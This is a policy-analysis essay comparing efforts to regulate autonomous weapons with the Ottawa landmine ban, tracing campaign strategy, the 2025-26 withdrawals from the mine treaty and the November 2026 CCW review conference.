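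Human Rights Watch had replied in 2016 that negotiators usually settle definitions last. Delegates were still arguing about the definition of an anti-personnel mine at the final conference in Oslo. This is accurate but gives the campaign limited help, because everyone already knew what a landmine was. The delegates started from an existing legal text and disagreed about borderline cases such as anti-handling devices. Horowitz and Macdonald conclude that negotiators would almost certainly have to define autonomous weapons first.

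The campaign also had no victims to point to. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers each had a simple message, that mines maim civilians and that blinding is cruel. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, since a robot may fire the same bullet as a soldier. The laser campaign was also preemptive, but the ICRC used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War, and the public could readily imagine losing its sight. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer think it also makes the danger sound like science fiction, which lets opponents call the discussion premature.

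Human Rights Watch answered this objection with the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone affordable measures against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. It also argued that governments would be reluctant to give up a technology they had invested heavily in. These are good reasons to act early, but they do not create the public pressure that victims brought to the mine campaign. A 2015 international survey cited by Human Rights Watch found that 67% of respondents wanted a ban. That suggests wide sympathy, though answering a survey takes little commitment.

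Horowitz and Macdonald consider military value potentially the most important difference between mines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what mines did, except perhaps in Korea. Autonomous weapons might intercept swarms of missiles, fight faster than a human operator could react, or keep working when communications failed. A government that gave them up would also have to worry about rivals that did not. Human Rights Watch counters, as it did with the lasers, that any lead would be brief and an arms race would leave everyone worse off. That argument can persuade a government only if the government believes its rivals are complying. Crootof doubted that anyone could tell, because autonomy is hidden in a weapon's software.

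The central legal argument against mines was weaker when applied to robots. An anti-personnel mine cannot tell soldiers from civilians because of how its trigger works, but the claim that robots will never be able to do so is a prediction. Human Rights Watch defended that claim in 2016 by arguing that recognising a fighter, or a soldier who is surrendering, requires reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Lewis thought it too early to say that a machine could never do this, and added that machines should be judged against human soldiers, who also make mistakes. Rosert and Sauer oppose autonomous weapons but advise campaigners not to depend on an argument that better technology could disprove.

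### From a ban to a duty of human control

Rosert and Sauer made three recommendations. Campaigners should emphasise human dignity, arguing that it is wrong to delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine, however accurate it becomes. They should seek a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon that nobody can define. And they should stay in the CCW and try to replace its custom of consensus with majority voting, which the convention permits.

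Better sensors cannot refute the dignity argument, but anyone who shares Lewis's premise will reject that argument if robots turn out to kill fewer civilians. The affront to dignity that worries critics of autonomous weapons is also present in landmines, because a mine that kills whoever steps on it reduces a person to a weight. But the public case for the Ottawa Treaty rested on indiscriminate killing and lasting harm, so campaigners who rely on dignity can cite the 1997 ban more easily than the reasons for it.

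The advice to stay in the CCW came from comparing the two campaigns' support among governments. Canada had led the mine negotiations out of the CCW after a consensus for a ban had begun to form. In 2020 only 30 CCW members backed a ban on autonomous weapons, up from 14 in 2016. Austria was the only EU country among them, and neither Canada nor Norway, which had led the cluster munition negotiations, had championed a ban. A ban can succeed even if few states support it at first. Only 25 had supported a declaration against cluster munitions when Norway began the process that banned them, but they included several European middle powers. An obvious obstacle to Rosert and Sauer's alternative is that the military powers that benefit from the consensus rule have every reason to defend it.

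The campaign had already begun to change its demand. In March 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019), speaking for the campaign at the CCW, asked for a treaty that would prohibit weapons operating without meaningful human control and establish the principle that states must maintain such control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published that November, developed this into a treaty design. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor readings, but would restrict only some of them. The campaign took this broad scope from Moyes's work on target profiles.

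The proposed treaty would begin with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would therefore ban systems that by their nature cannot be kept under such control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. The campaign suggested that it could also ban systems that target people, even if a human controls them, because they reduce people to data such as weight, heat or sound. All other sensor-triggered weapons would remain legal, subject to rules on their use. Operators might have to understand a system before activating it, and the treaty might limit how long and over what area it could operate.

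*Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a question-and-answer paper the campaign published in February, explains how the proposed treaty would affect existing weapons (Docherty, 2020). Switching on a weapon would not count as meaningful control. Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, would probably stay legal because they target munitions, operate within tight limits and allow a human to intervene. By the same criteria, an anti-personnel mine would fall under the proposed ban on targeting people, while an anti-vehicle mine would have to meet the rules on human control.

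The result resembles both mine agreements. The proposed ban on targeting people follows the Ottawa Treaty, and the rules for other weapons are close to what Lewis had wanted, including the limits on area and the operator's power to intervene. The main remaining disagreement was over weapons that target people, which Lewis would have allowed in some circumstances if they could discriminate well enough.

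The campaign also used the mine ban in a narrower way. Docherty cited it as evidence that international law already prohibits weapons that escape human control once they are in place, while conceding that the treaty does not use the word "control". Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) said that no single source "constitutes a model response". It used the Ottawa Treaty as a model for the proposed prohibitions, including their application in peacetime as well as war. It based the general duty of control on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which first requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and then sets out detailed rules for doing so.

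The campaign followed the mine ban's example on where to negotiate more closely than Rosert and Sauer advised. Docherty doubted that the CCW would produce a treaty while a few military powers could block it, and named an independent process led by like-minded states as an alternative.

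## The search for an Ottawa-style treaty while states leave the mine ban, 2021 to 2026

Two years later, Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) proposed the independent process Docherty had suggested as a main recommendation, alongside a second route through the UN General Assembly.

Two meetings had strengthened the case for leaving the CCW. In December 2021 most CCW members asked the convention's sixth review conference for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, so the conference only told a group of experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". When the experts met the following March, Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling. The dispute took up two of the group's five days. Human Rights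 Watch concluded that the CCW would at best produce a voluntary commitment.

### What Human Rights Watch wanted to borrow

It took three treaties as models. Governments negotiated the 1997 mine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban in independent processes, and the 2017 nuclear weapons ban in a conference that the General Assembly convened. Each time, they had first failed to get what they wanted from a forum that works by consensus.

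Human Rights Watch wanted to copy four features of earlier treaty processes, which were a shared purpose, decisions by vote, an early deadline, and a place in the talks for small states, survivors and campaigners. The first two reinforce each other. In the independent processes on mines and cluster munitions, a government had to endorse a declaration in favour of a treaty before it could take a full part in the final negotiations, which kept out states that wanted no treaty. A rule allowing decisions by a two-thirds vote then stopped any single participant from blocking the text. Delegates never needed a vote on mines or cluster munitions, but they did on nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against that treaty and another state abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone would have defeated it.

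Some governments worried that a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch answered that the Ottawa Treaty had 164 members and the CCW had 126. Those figures have since changed to 162 and 128. Other governments had said privately that starting a rival process might look like bad faith while the CCW was still discussing the subject. Human Rights Watch replied that CCW members had called the convention "an appropriate framework" in 2019, which implies that there could be others.

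A more serious objection is that only the CCW's talks include all the main military powers. A treaty without them might bind only countries that were never going to build the weapons. Human Rights Watch replied that users and producers often join independent talks. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of those that had produced or used them, took part in negotiating the ban on them. The group added that a strong treaty influences countries that don't join by stigmatising the weapon.

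Its third model, however, supports the objection. No nuclear-armed state joined the nuclear talks, so the treaty bound only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise achieve little directly if the weapons remained limited to a few rich armies that stayed out of it. But it would restrain many of the eventual users if the weapons became cheap enough for dozens of countries to build, as mines did.

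### From a total ban to two sets of rules

Campaigners no longer sought the complete ban they had demanded in 2013. Human Rights Watch adopted the combination of prohibitions and rules that the campaign had outlined in 2019, but it now demanded a ban on systems that target people, which the campaign had suggested only as a possibility. The ICRC had recommended a similar combination in May 2021, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Because the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, that ban would extend a rule that members of the Ottawa Treaty already accept for anti-personnel mines.

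Many governments also came to favour combining prohibitions with restrictions, which diplomats call the two-track approach. In 2022 eight states proposed a CCW protocol to prohibit autonomous weapons that violate the laws of war or are designed for use outside meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Seven European states wanted to prohibit weapons that operate with no human control at all. As Human Rights Watch describes them, neither proposal included a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the part of the campaigners' plan that draws most on the mine ban.

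The two-track approach attracts more governments but makes the Ottawa procedure harder to copy. In 1997 states had to sign a declaration to join the final talks, and they knew that signing meant agreeing to give up anti-personnel mines. A state that signs up to "prohibitions and regulations" on autonomous weapons may expect to prohibit almost nothing. If so, a declaration with that wording would not keep out governments that want a weak treaty, and they could use their votes to get one.

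### The mine ban loses five members

While campaigners were promoting the Ottawa Treaty as a model, five of its members decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). All five cited the threat from Russia. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December and Finland's in January. Poland's followed on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines.

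Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war stays bound until the war ends. On 21 July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for this, and at their annual meeting in December the other members declared that it "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine did not attend. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

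The United States also loosened its policy on 2 December 2025, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the restrictions that the Biden administration had adopted in 2022. Abramson reports that the new directive removes geographic limits and lets combatant commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. The Ottawa Treaty bans these mines too. It was unclear whether the United States was still sending mines to Ukraine.

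This weakens the best evidence that the treaty restrains countries outside it, which was American conduct after 1997. For more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties, the United States hardly used mines and made no new ones. That is a substantial achievement for a treaty the country never joined. But the restraint depended on presidential policy, which a single memorandum withdrew.

Other figures are better for the treaty. Tonga joined just before the withdrawals began and Lebanon has joined since, although membership has fallen to 162 states from the 166 that Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported a year earlier. Members and former members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield in their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 anti-personnel mines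 during 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from the mine clearance charity MAG.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) notes that this is the highest total since 2020, though far below the 26,000 a year estimated for mines in the 1990s. At least 84% of the casualties were civilians. The withdrawals cannot explain the rise, since none took effect until the last days of the year. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, accounted for half of the total, and neither is a party to the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

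The *Monitor* also reported new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries. Ukraine is the only one of those five states bound by the ban.

### What the withdrawals imply for other bans

Abramson writes that some delegations at the December 2025 meeting acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. Others denied that any military use of mines could outweigh the human harm. The members' final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too mild.

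Sceptics of weapons bans can argue that governments keep to a ban only while they think they can do without the weapon. In the 1990s the ICRC persuaded many officers that anti-personnel mines rarely affected the outcome of a war. After 2022 governments near Russia concluded that they might need mines after all. A ban on autonomous weapons would start from a worse position and be under strain from the day it opened for signature, because armies already expect a great deal from these weapons.

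Defenders of the Ottawa Treaty can reply that only five of its 166 members left, all of them near the same hostile power. That count somewhat overstates the treaty's strength, because a country with no threatening neighbour gives up little by staying. Members that face a possible invasion are a better test of how a ban holds up under pressure, and since 2022 several of the most exposed have left or stopped complying. Still, the ban had bound most of these states for more than a decade before then. A treaty that prevents the laying of mines for that long does some good even if it fails later, because it leaves fewer mines to clear.

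That last point is weaker for autonomous weapons, which leave no comparable contamination. A ban on them would also be easier to abandon. Poland has to build or buy mines before it can lay them, while an army with remotely operated drones might need only new software to let them choose their own targets. Governments might join such a treaty more readily if they knew they could reverse course quickly, but they would have less reason to trust that their rivals had not already done so.

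The two-track approach would relieve some of the pressure by leaving many weapons legal within limits, possibly including the AI-enabled anti-vehicle mines that Sauer imagines on NATO's eastern border. But the five departing states have just rejected a rule against victim-activated weapons designed for use against people, and joining a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would mean accepting a broader version of that rule.

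### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 22 October an Irish-led group of 50 states, among them France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, had called for a mandate to negotiate one. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with an expert group presenting a draft protocol at the end. *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting of these details. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, and the United Kingdom did not sign the Irish statement.

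Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico had already belonged to the core group behind the mine ban, New Zealand to the group behind the cluster munitions ban, and Brazil to the group behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Midway through the week, the campaign published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Guardian put the number of states pressing for a new law at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

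*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how opponents weakened the text. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put all the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another disputed sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

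During the last night the majority made one concession after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three neither was in the draft. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

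The wording was close to that of 2021. After five years of talks, "an instrument" had replaced "possible measures", but the verb and the consensus rule were the same. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, was more hopeful. He told the news agency AFP that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which governments can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). That would preserve the two-track approach in practice, although the phrase describing it had disappeared from the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

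### Is this 1996 again?

Both review conferences disappointed a large group of states because a few others could block consensus. The 2026 conference adopted no rules, whereas the one that closed in May 1996 adopted Amended Protocol II, which was binding and already in force when the Ottawa Treaty took effect.

The better result in 1996 may have made it easier to leave the CCW, because it had finished its work on mines and governments that wanted more had no reason to wait. The new mandate runs until 2028, so a government reluctant to break with its allies can say that the CCW should have its two years first. The private worry about bad faith that Human Rights Watch described in 2022 will apply again.

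Some campaigners do not want to wait. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to seek rules elsewhere. In a comment below the article, someone named Paul Hannon, which is also the name of the former head of Mines Action Canada, agrees that the remaining pathways to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW". In 1996 a foreign minister made the comparable proposal, with a date, to 50 governments at a conference. The closing-night reports by ABC News, The New Indian Express and Løvold mention no government making such a proposal.

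Rosert and Sauer's 2020 comparison offers two rough tests of whether a breakaway process is ready to begin: support from about a third of all states, and a state willing to lead. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64.

| What the states backed | Number | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on autonomous weapons, 2020 | 30 | 16% |
| The Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate, October 2026 | 50 | 26% |
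| Starting negotiations on a legal instrument, ICRC count, 2026 | More than 70 | More than 36% |
| A binding instrument, campaign's count, November 2026 | 98 | 51% |

On the last two counts, the movement comfortably passes the first test. But the rows measure different commitments, so the rise from 30 to 98 does not mean that support for a ban has tripled. Supporting a binding instrument commits a government to less than supporting a ban does. A binding protocol could restate existing law and prohibit nothing new, as the bracketed text in Geneva showed, so a government can favour one and still buy autonomous weapons.

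Leadership has improved since 2020, when Austria was the only EU country that supported a ban. Ireland has now organised a coalition that includes France, Germany and Italy, all with large arms industries. But the coalition was formed to negotiate inside the CCW, and some members may have signed because Russia and the United States would take part. If Ireland or Austria invited states to talks elsewhere, with a declaration naming the weapons to be prohibited, the response would show how many of the 98 would go ahead without Russia and the United States.
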